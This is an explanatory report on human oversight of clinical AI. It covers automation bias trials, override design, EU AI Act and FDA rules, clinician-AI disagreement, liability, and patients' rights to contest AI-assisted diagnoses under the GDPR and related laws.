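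Communicating uncertainty needs similar care, since a system can report high confidence in a wrong answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or alongside the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three different language models. Three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. Physicians who saw the additional information scored 7.6 points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

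This is the most promising remedy tested so far, although the trial can't show which addition helped. It also creates a new risk. If all three rating models make the same mistake, the light will be green beside a wrong answer. A hospital that adopts the idea should find out how often that happens before telling staff how to interpret a green light.

Recording the clinician's view before the output appears lets the hospital compare the first view, the output and the final decision, and see in which direction the software shifts clinicians' decisions. Without that first view, the hospital cannot tell from the records whether a doctor followed the system or agreed with it independently. Recording it is weak protection for the individual patient, however. Physicians in the CORA study recorded their answers first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. A full written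 opinion every time would be too slow, but a triage nurse can choose one of five urgency levels in a couple of seconds.

The hospital has to staff for the time clinicians need to check the system's outputs, because interface design cannot create that time. It should measure how long a proper check takes, multiply that by the expected number of outputs, and schedule that many hours. If there aren't enough hours, checking the high-risk outputs thoroughly is better than having someone click through all of them.

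Institutions should put clinicians' authority to disagree with the system in writing. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a paper on the legitimacy of clinical AI, argues that institutions should define who reviews a decision, when, with what information, and with what power to reverse it. A junior doctor should be able to set an output aside without asking a senior colleague, at least when doing so keeps the patient's options open. Managers should not use agreement with the software as a performance measure, since a doctor who learns that her "compliance" is 88% and the department's average is 96% will feel pressure to agree more often.

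Clinicians should be able to override an output in one step, with no more clicks than accepting it. The override also has to reach every system that acted on the output. Otherwise, if a doctor rejects a dose that the pharmacy has already received, the system records her disagreement but the pharmacy's order stays the same.

When a system fails to flag a problem such as sepsis, clinicians have no alert to override, and a busy clinician may take the lack of one as reassurance. Staff need to be able to escalate a patient the system has missed as easily as they can dismiss an alert. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in healthcare, recommends testing how staff respond when the software withholds a recommendation as well as when it gives a wrong one.

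Clinicians should give their reasons after the override takes effect, so that paperwork never delays care. A short list of options is usually enough: wrong input, missing information, unsuitable patient, patient's preference, or a different clinical judgement. The reports should go to both the hospital's safety team and the developer, who should have a deadline for replying. One override citing an out-of-date patient weight shows little, but 14 in a week from the same ward probably mean that a data feed is broken. Clinicians who never hear what happened to their reports will soon start choosing the first option on the list, whatever their actual reason.

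An override rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a rate of 2% could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Planting errors, which a later section covers, can show which is true.

### What Article 14 and the FDA require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

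- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

Choosing a safe state needs thought in medicine. For an automated insulin pump, this might be the wearer's usual fixed rate, because cutting off insulin altogether could cause serious harm.

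The list in Article 14 covers knowledge and the practical means to intervene quite well, but it does not mention time. If a provider supplied a perfect override button to a hospital that gave each doctor five seconds to use it, Article 14 would offer little basis for blaming the provider. Article 26(2) requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it only obliges providers to enable awareness of the bias, not to prevent it. The physicians in the Pakistani trial followed bad advice despite 20 hours of training, so requiring only awareness is probably not enough.

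They also see a mismatch between the awareness duty, which falls on the AI system's provider, and automation bias itself, which occurs in the hospital, partly because of workload and organisation. Enforcement would be difficult, because a regulator often can't prove that a doctor relied too much on an output without knowing what the right decision would have been. They suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. Article 14 will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, so there is still time to do this.

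In the United States, the independent-review condition helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software must meet four criteria to fall outside the device definition: it does not analyse medical images or signals, it works with medical information, it supports a health professional's decisions, and it enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The skin-lesion tool fails the first criterion because it analyses a photograph, so it is a device no matter how well its recommendations are explained.

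The FDA's current guidance, which is not binding, dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. To satisfy the independent-review criterion, it recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use and patients, the inputs and their required quality, and, in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient (full text in Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026).

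Unlike Article 14, the guidance addresses time directly. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a tool that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. If the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a device. The National Law Review notes that the 2026 guidance removed most of the wording under which time-critical software automatically failed the third criterion, and now considers urgency and the level of automation under the fourth.

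A product that fails the criterion can still be sold, but it must meet the rules for devices. A product that passes all four criteria is exempt from those rules. The exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation can rely on their own judgement, but CORA showed its sources and still persuaded physicians to give up correct answers. The exemption depends on what the software is intended to enable, and the guidance suggests that only some developers may need usability tests. A hospital buying exempt software should therefore ask for evidence that clinicians catch its errors.

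### Defer, overrule or ask someone else

A clinician who has the knowledge, time, authority and technical means to override an AI system must still decide what to do when she disagrees with it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) uses an invented case to examine three answers from the literature.

A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in a minor lung artery. Untreated embolisms can kill, but the usual treatment, an anticoagulant, can cause serious bleeding, and this patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. Guidelines don't settle what to do about such a small clot. PE-TER, a well-validated system that performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of anticoagulant.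 Dr Parker, an experienced physician, prefers close monitoring without the drug. The patient is stable, and is worried about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them.

Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor who takes evidence seriously should align her verdict with the system's if it has more knowledge than she does, although they worry about what this does to patient-centred care. Pozzi and colleagues object that good performance does not make the system an expert on this patient. PE-TER can compare the patient with thousands of similar people, but Dr Parker has seen her and heard her fears, and is also the one who must explain the decision.

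Many guidelines require that a human can always overrule the system. Pozzi and colleagues find them too vague about when a human should do so. A doctor who simply dislikes algorithms could discard a warning that would have saved a life. They cite the 2015 crash on the Smiler rollercoaster in England, in which five people were seriously injured after staff overrode a computerised safety system. Limiting clinicians to accepting or rejecting a recommendation outright also wastes information, since PE-TER's recommendation might lead Dr Parker to a short course of anticoagulation that she had not considered.

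Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a second physician decides whenever the system contradicts the first. Pozzi and colleagues reply that there may not be time for this when a patient has an embolism, and that the second physician might suggest a third treatment. The objection about time seems weak in their own example, where Dr Parker proposes to watch a stable patient, so a ten-minute call to a colleague would do little harm.

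A rule that sends a case to a colleague only when the doctor and the system disagree misses the cases where both are wrong in the same way. Suppose each gets a yes-or-no diagnosis right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 180 times, and a colleague will review those. In about 10 more, both will be wrong and nobody will check. If their mistakes tend to coincide, that number will be higher. A hospital could send a sample of agreed cases to a second reader who sees neither answer. The rule also depends on doctors recording their own view before they see the system's, because if the system changes their minds first, the disagreement is never recorded.

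When a doctor disagrees with the system, Pozzi and colleagues recommend asking what the disagreement is about. The doctor may have evidence that the system lacks, or may have the same evidence but weigh the risks differently. The disagreement may also be about what the patient values. In the embolism case, both recommendations are cautious, one about clots and the other about bleeding. A conversation with the patient could resolve that disagreement even if more data might not.

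They conclude that no standard protocol can fit every disagreement. That is right about the decision itself, but a hospital still needs a default procedure for disagreements at three in the morning. A reasonable one is for the doctor to check the inputs, state any relevant information the system lacks, and take the course that keeps more options open while she gets advice. Following it still takes judgement in this case. Monitoring keeps treatment available, but another clot could kill the patient before staff give the drug. A short course of anticoagulation would be a compromise, but it isn't automatically safer because it carries some risk of both bleeding and another clot.

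### When overrides lower accuracy

The evidence so far concerns clinicians who trusted a system too much. They can also reject good advice because they trust it too little, and this mistake does more harm as systems improve.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group, so the physicians with access to it mostly failed to benefit from its better answers. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, physicians improved whether AI gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians and AI together did not reliably outperform AI alone. GPT-4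 is long out of date, and BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can outperform people who have access to it on complex reasoning tasks.

CORA's results suggest the same thing. On the 192 questions for which Chanda and colleagues break down its accuracy by citation support, CORA answered about 87% correctly. The physicians answered 82.6% correctly with its help. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of questions, but the physicians would probably have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

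A simple model shows when overrides help. Let a be the share of cases in which the system is right, c the share of its errors that clinicians replace with the right answer, and w the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override. With overrides, the share of right decisions is a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c. This is greater than a when

c/w > a/(1 − a).

Suppose clinicians correct 60% of a system's errors and wrongly change 10% of its correct outputs. If the system is right 80% of the time, their overrides raise accuracy to 84%. If it is right 95% of the time, the same behaviour lowers accuracy to 88.5%, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to change. Overrides stop improving accuracy once the system is right about 86% of the time.

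A hospital could limit overrides instead of removing them. If clinicians override the 95%-accurate system only when they can name a fact it lacked, the share of its errors they correct (c) might fall to 40%, and the share of its correct outputs they wrongly override (w) might fall to 1%. Accuracy would then be about 96%, higher than with the system alone. A hospital might therefore ask staff for a specific reason when they override a system that has proved much more accurate than they are, and let them override other systems without giving one.

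Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. In 1,000 decisions with the 95% system and the original behaviour, clinicians correct 30 errors and overturn 95 correct answers. If a wrong override means a repeat blood test (1 unit of harm) and an uncorrected error means a dangerous dose (10 units), the overrides prevent 300 units of harm and cause 95, so they protect patients overall even though they lower accuracy. If a wrong override means withholding an urgent treatment, overrides could easily cause more harm than they prevent.

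The trials favour the software because their written cases contain everything the examiners consider relevant. The doctor has no chance to notice that the patient is confused or has stopped taking a tablet. Real images allow a fairer comparison for some tasks. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which 9.1% of 5,264 AI-assisted readings went from wrong to right, and more readings changed for the better than for the worse. A value of w from exam questions should not be used on a ward until it has been measured there.

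### Who is blamed

Clinicians also consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly improve their judgements of the physician.

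Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave participants a description of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when the radiologist had used no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it. Results for a missed cancer followed the same pattern. Participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate with other jurors, so real verdicts may differ.

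A doctor who knows about these results has a reason to follow advice she believes is wrong, and that reason is strongest in the cases where the hospital wants her to speak up. If she follows the advice and it fails, the software was wrong too, but if she rejects it and it was right, the record shows that she ignored a warning.

Bernstein and colleagues also found that disclosing the AI's false-alarm rate might help clinicians. When participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. The effect in the cancer case was smaller and could have been due to chance. To keep doctors from bearing the blame for a system they did not choose and cannot change, a hospital should record the system's false-alarm rate at the time of each decision, together with the clinician's reason for overriding.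 It could also promise to support staff who override in good faith and document why.

A viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Abulibdeh and colleagues, summarised in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), argues that having a human in the loop is often symbolic because of time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints. It recommends shifting liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Those organisations control the rota, the interface and the choice of product, so they can prevent more errors than a doctor who has 90 seconds to make a decision.

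### Relying less on the individual clinician

The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II questions whether clinicians should be the main safeguard. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he argues that most lack the expertise or time to evaluate medical AI. More training will improve their knowledge, but automation bias and rushed work will remain.

His best example is an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital. A radiologist elsewhere could look at many images without discovering this. The flaw shows up only when someone compares results across hospitals, which is a job for a regulator, a developer or a well-staffed safety team.

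In the short term, Price would give clinicians narrow, clearly defined roles, supported by onboarding and continued monitoring. In the long term, he wants developers to test systems as independent tools that can work with little clinical supervision, and experts to audit random samples after launch. This could help places with few specialists. A clinic with no dermatologist may have nobody qualified to override the lesion tool, in which case a design that depends on such a person would not protect patients there.

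Price's plan works best against flaws that affect many patients in the same way. It does less for Dr Parker's patient, whose fear of bleeding would not appear in any audit of average performance. Random audits also find rare errors slowly, as the arithmetic for Utah's renewals showed. And clinicians who seldom make a decision themselves may lose the skill to take over when the software fails, which a later section covers.

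An institution can combine the two approaches. It can establish how accurate the system is, for whom, and whether that is changing, and tell clinicians plainly. Clinicians can then concentrate on what they are well placed to notice, such as a wrong input, a recent change in the patient or a treatment the patient does not want. This may be ambitious for a hospital with little money. Price notes that many smaller hospitals lack the staff to test AI locally and end up handing the job back to their clinicians.

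## Giving patients the information and the legal right to contest

Even a well-supported clinician will miss some errors, and the patient may be the only person with the evidence to catch them. For example, a man may have watched his mole change for three months, while neither the software nor the clinic's records include that history. To use what he knows, he needs to be able to find out that software analyzed his photograph and what it relied on, and he needs a legal right to have a person reconsider the decision.

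### Thirteen items of information

The ethicists Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that a right to disagree is empty on its own. They ask what a patient who already has a diagnosis would need to know to dispute it.

In "The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics", Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to contest four aspects of an AI diagnosis. The first is the use of their personal data, which may be sensitive, out of date or wrong. The second is possible bias, because patients have a right to protect themselves against discrimination. The third is the system's performance, because even an accurate system misdiagnoses some people. The fourth is how the hospital divides the work between software and staff, since a poor division can encourage automation bias.

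These four give thirteen items of information. The table applies them to the patient whose mole scored 12%, below the clinic's 20% threshold, and who went home with a "benign" label. The details are invented, and the error rates are those used earlier for grading.

| Item | What the clinic would tell him |
|---|---|
| **Data** | |
| 1. Types of data | The software used one photograph of your mole and your age. |
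| 2. Sources | A nurse took the photograph here on 3 March. Your age came from your medical record. |
| **Bias** | |
| 3. Training data | The developer trained the software on 60,000 photographs, mostly of people with light skin. |
| 4. Who labelled them | Dermatologists labelled the photographs, using biopsy results where they had them. |
| 5. Bias tests | The developer compared results by age and sex, but not by skin colour. |
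| **Performance** | |
| 6. Performance | The software finds 95 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 harmless lesions. |
| 7. How the developer measured it | The test covered 10,000 lesions at two hospitals, which used a different camera from ours. |
| 8. Key indicators | The mole's even colour lowered the score, and its irregular border raised it. |
| 9. Alternatives | The software gave a 12% probability of cancer. We refer patients at 20%. |
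| 10. When we would reconsider | We will look again if the mole grows, bleeds or changes colour. |
| **Division of labour** | |
| 11. The software's part | It labelled the photograph before anyone here looked at it. |
| 12. The staff's part | A clinician accepted the label. No dermatologist has examined you. |
| 13. Responsibility | The clinic is legally responsible for the diagnosis. |

Some items matter much more than others. At the error rates in item 6, the software labels 7,850 of 10,000 lesions benign, and 10 of those, or about one in 785, are cancers. A patient who hears only that figure will probably go home reassured. From item 9 he learns that his own risk is 12%, more than 90 times higher, which is a good reason to ask for a second photograph.

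A patient with dark skin might start with items 3 and 5. Ploug and Holm would let a patient with an initial case for bias request an individual investigation. They suggest rerunning the software on suitably modified data to see whether the result changes.

However, none of the thirteen items would necessarily show this patient that the problem was a blurred photograph. Item 2 gives the source of the data but not its quality. A clinic that adopts the list should therefore also offer patients a copy of the input, since they can recognise a blurred photograph or someone else's weight without technical knowledge.

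### Whether this asks for less than explainability

Ploug and Holm compare their list with simulatability, a very strict standard under which a person must be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Nobody can do this for a deep-learning model, so requiring it would rule out some of the most accurate systems. The thirteen items on their list mostly concern how the developer built and tested the system and who did what. Ploug and Holm conclude that contestability is a weaker requirement and does not reduce performance, although collecting the information and training staff to provide it cost money.

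They are right about simulatability, but few people who call for explainable AI want to repeat millions of multiplications. *“Just” accuracy?*, a paper on allocating medical resources, describes explainability as being able to know how and why an algorithm produced an output, and treats it as a matter of degree. Item 8 calls for some explainability in this sense, because the clinic can't say that an irregular border raised the score unless it can find out whether it did.

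That is difficult with images. Van Kolfschooten notes that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, do not necessarily give people the information they need to understand it. A map that highlights the whole mole would technically satisfy item 8 but give the patient almost no information. The clinic could instead run the software on different inputs, such as three new photographs, and compare the results. This works with any model, so it supports the claim that contestability need not reduce accuracy. It also helps the patient even if nobody can explain why the score changed. If the three photographs score 9%, 14% and 31%, the original "benign" label was not reliable.

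Contestability therefore requires less information about the model's internal workings than full explainability does, but more about almost everything else. Even a fully transparent formula could fail items 5, 7 and 12.

Ploug and Holm also limit their list to decisions that must serve the patient's interest. They accept that the requirements could reasonably be stronger where interests conflict, as in lending or the courts. Some medical decisions look more like those cases. Emergency triage moves one patient ahead of another, and a coverage decision weighs a patient's treatment against the payer's budget. In those settings, a patient may also need to know the rule used to rank people and why it is considered fair.

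### Will patients use it?

Ploug and Holm expect most patients to be satisfied with their clinician's explanation, so the hospital must be able to provide the listed information but only has to do so when a patient asks. The only duty that applies in every case is to tell the patient that an AI system gave advice and that the clinician used it.

*Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports discussions among 31 British developers, pathologists, patient representatives and other experts about software that reads cell samples from the gullet. Participants thought too much information could do harm and preferred a basic overview that told people where to find more. One said that transparency "matters most when errors occur", because patients then need to question a decision or get a second opinion.

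Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021) held 15 focus groups with 87 patients in the United States for *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Participants wanted to be able to dispute an AI recommendation and correct it if it was wrong, and some had already found serious errors in their own medical records. But 45% had worked in healthcare or health science, 93% were white, and none reported that AI had ever affected their care, so other patients may be less confident about arguing with a hospital.

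The information can be useful even if few patients act on it. Suppose 2% of the 7,840 patients with harmless lesions contest their "benign" label. If the 10 patients with missed cancers objected at the same rate, the clinic would expect to find 0.2 cancers a year this way. If 20% of them objected because their moles were changing, the clinic could find two cancers by handling about 159 requests, which would take about 40 hours at 15 minutes each. The benefit depends on patients with missed cancers objecting more often than others, so the clinic should tell everyone which changes to watch for and give patients their own scores.

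It also should not count on patients to find most of its errors, because even in the better case, eight of the ten cancers remain unfound. Yu adds that people with the same formal rights are not equally able to use them, and that those who could benefit most may find them hardest to use.

### Are human doctors held to the same standard?

Pathologists and developers in Redrup Hill and colleagues' workshops complained that people treat AI as a special case. Laboratories don't tell patients how they process a slide, so these participants found it odd to require a detailed account of the software.

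Ploug and Holm agree that doctors can be biased and make mistakes, and that nobody can fully reconstruct their reasoning either, but conclude that patients should therefore be able to contest doctors' diagnoses too. The requirements would differ, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training dataset, but Ploug and Holm leave it to others to specify them.

Items 1, 2, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 13 apply almost unchanged to a human diagnosis, and a good doctor already answers most of them in ordinary conversation. The items specific to software are justified because a gap in the training data affects every clinic that uses the product, not just one doctor's patients as a doctor's blind spot would. Patients can also question a doctor on the spot, but the software's developer may be in another country.

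### Is accuracy enough?

The remaining objection is that patients need a correct diagnosis, not the reasons for it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. One camp follows the philosopher Alex London, who values accuracy above explainability. Doctors have long prescribed drugs such as lithium because trials showed they work, without knowing exactly how. The other camp follows Luciano Floridi, who would add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics: autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice.

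According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues take a position close to London's. They argue that accuracy is enough to justify day-to-day clinical decisions and that the best reason to demand explanations is to improve the care of future patients.

However, as the pneumonia algorithm showed, accuracy in one hospital may not carry over to another. One paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training. In a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. A patient who asks whether the developer tested the software on the camera being used is asking about accuracy, which items 5 to 7 are meant to address.

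The clinic also can't tell from average accuracy which patients the software got wrong. If the software is right 99% of the time, a patient who learns that his photograph was blurred has good evidence that he is in the other 1%. Drug trials have the same limitation, but doctors usually see whether a drug is working, whereas they may hear nothing from a patient they sent home with a missed cancer.

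Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, suggest judging opaque tools by whether professionals can justify relying on them. This is a sensible test when deciding whether to buy a tool. They limit their argument to trust and the patient's experience, and acknowledge that explainability also supports contestability, error analysis and legal accountability. A hospital that has good reason to trust a tool in general can still owe a patient an answer about their own photograph.

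### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Ploug and Holm's list is an ethical proposal. The nearest legal right in the EU is in Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions.

In the leading case, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor assessment of her. She asked how SCHUFA had reached that assessment. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

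The CJEU (2023) held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court held that calculating a credit score could be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the agency would say that it had not made the decision, and the lender would not know how the score worked.

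The German court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, this finding showed that the score was a decision. The result might have been different if banks often ignored the score.

Article 22 is also a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never objects. An organisation may make a solely automated decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The court required the same protections in any national law that authorises such decisions. For decisions based on health data, Article 22(4) also requires explicit consent or a basis in law for reasons of substantial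 public interest.

### Why a clinician's signature matters

Van Kolfschooten applies the three conditions to medicine. She thinks that, after SCHUFA, an AI output can count as a decision even if a health professional has the last word, for example when software advises on who is eligible for a clinical trial. A cancer diagnosis plainly has a significant effect, but the condition that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing is harder to meet.

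Article 22 very probably applies when software classifies a scan as negative and nobody looks at it, but probably not when a clinician looks at the mole, considers the software's label and makes her own diagnosis. A clinician who signs whatever the software proposes falls between these cases. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities says that human involvement must be meaningful and must come from someone competent to change the decision, so a signature alone should not take a case outside Article 22. SCHUFA does not settle how much more is necessary, because the score in that case was plainly the product of automated profiling. Van Kolfschooten concludes that courts will probably have to decide case by case.

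The views that clinicians record before they see the output are useful evidence of whether the software is effectively deciding. Suppose those views differ from the software's label for 100 of 1,000 lesions. If the clinicians switch to the software's answer in 95 of those cases, they agree with it 99.5% of the time, and the software is effectively deciding. If they switch in only 30, they still agree 93% of the time, but they are clearly using their own judgement. A court that saw only the agreement rates might regard both as "almost all cases".

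The rule also means that a hospital may remove the patient's right to contest under Article 22 by adding a clinician to improve safety. If the clinician checks properly, the patient gains more than he loses. But if she has 90 seconds per case, he may lose the legal right and gain little protection. He would then have to find out how she works before he could argue that Article 22 still applies.

Even where Article 22 applies, it has limits that matter in medicine. Van Kolfschooten points out that human intervention comes at the end of the process, which may be after a robot has operated or a diagnosis has been delayed. The hospital is not required to act on the patient's view, and on her reading an automated procedure could even settle the dispute. A later section covers how a hospital should handle the challenge.

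The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, calls this a move away from the general ban on such decisions. In March, the digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise in the Council of the EU appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure.

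### The 2025 ruling on explanations

A person can't contest an automated decision without knowing something about how it was made. In 2025 the CJEU ruled on how much the GDPR entitles them to know. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

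The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so handing over the algorithm or describing every step in detail is not enough. The company must explain even a complex system. If it claims that the information includes a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't automatically exclude access because a trade secret is at stake.

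The court said the main purpose of this right is to let people express their view and contest the decision. Ploug and Holm had read the GDPR much the same way five years earlier.

The court also suggested explaining a decision by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For the mole, the clinic might write, "If you had been 70 instead of 45, the score would have been 22% and we would have referred you." This is easy for a number such as age but harder for a photograph, because changing a few pixels means nothing to the patient. The closest equivalent is probably to run the software on a new photograph.

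The words "actually applied" require the clinic to store the software version, the input and the threshold with every result. If the developer updates the software in April, the clinic can't use the new version to explain a result from March.

This right to an explanation depends on the decision being automated within the meaning of Article 22, but people have a right to see their own data either way. The court noted that people can use the general right of access to check the accuracy of their data, including a credit profile that a company has generated about them. By the same reasoning, a patient should be able to obtain both his photograph and his 12% score even if a clinician made the final decision. For many patients the right of access will be the most useful right in the GDPR, and the blurred photograph alone could be enough to reopen the case.

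### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act helps in some of the cases that Article 22 leaves out. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it can apply even when a human made the final choice. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

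The right in Article 86 covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare, but no others. It does not cover AI systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, which leaves out most diagnostic software. Article 86 does not mention devices, although Van Kolfschooten writes that it "explicitly excludes" decisions made with AI medical devices. Emergency triage is a listed use even when the system is also a device, so patients triaged by such a system should have the right.

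A small difference in what software does can determine whether it counts as a listed use. In guidance on the Commission's website, the AI Act Service Desk gives the example of a public authority that uses software to invite people to breast screening. This is a listed use if the software also assesses whether they are eligible, but generally not if it only identifies people who need preventive care.

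Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to refer mainly to the GDPR's right to an explanation. On this reading, the two rights together cover triage reasonably well but leave a large gap in diagnosis.

| Decision | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Software clears a scan that nobody looks at | Very probably | No |
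| A clinician diagnoses a mole after seeing the software's label | Only if her involvement is not meaningful | No |
| A nurse confirms a triage score | Only if the nurse's involvement is not meaningful | Yes |
| Software alone refuses someone a place in a public screening programme | Very probably | Only if the GDPR right does not apply |

The mole patient is in the second row, the most common position for diagnostic AI. He has a right to access his data and whatever rights national patients' rights law provides, but he may have no EU right to an explanation of the software's role.

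Article 86 entitles patients to an explanation but does not require anyone to reconsider the decision. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. Like the Act's other duties for listed uses, this duty starts in December 2027. Patients probably can't rely on Article 86 before then either, because it depends on the system being classed as high-risk.

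### The United Kingdom and the United States

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. They relax the general ban on solely automated decisions, but keep tight limits when a significant decision uses health data. The organisation then needs the patient's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis plus a substantial public interest. The Act therefore loosens the rules much less for clinical decisions than for lending decisions, for example.

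Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The EU has this test only in guidance. The test does not fully settle whether an AI tool's report counts as a "decision" at all, a question that Redrup Hill and colleagues' participants raised in 2023. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it. The organisation must give people information about solely automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK has no equivalent of Article 86, so a patient whose nurse meaningfully reviewed a triage score has no specific right to be told what the software contributed.

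The United States has no general federal duty to tell patients about AI, and state laws differ. Under California's AB 3030, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. As with Article 22, a clinician's review removes the patient's entitlement, and a quick glance may be hard to tell from a real review.

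Texas takes almost the opposite approach. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a health service or treatment by the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. In Texas, the mole patient would therefore learn about the software even though a clinician made the diagnosis. Van Kolfschooten finds it unclear whether health professionals in the EU must tell patients each time they use AI.

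None of these state laws gives patients a right to have a diagnosis reconsidered, but a notice at least lets them know there is something to contest. A good notice would, as Yu advises, describe what the AI does in the patient's care, since "we use AI" could refer to the appointment system. For the mole, two sentences would be enough: "Software assessed your photograph and a clinician accepted its result. You can ask for the score, a copy of the photograph or another examination."

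### Refusing AI altogether

Contesting an output is different from refusing AI. The mole patient might be happy to let the software try again with a sharper photograph, while another patient might refuse any use of software before there is a result to dispute. Participants in the study by Richardson and colleagues wanted both options.

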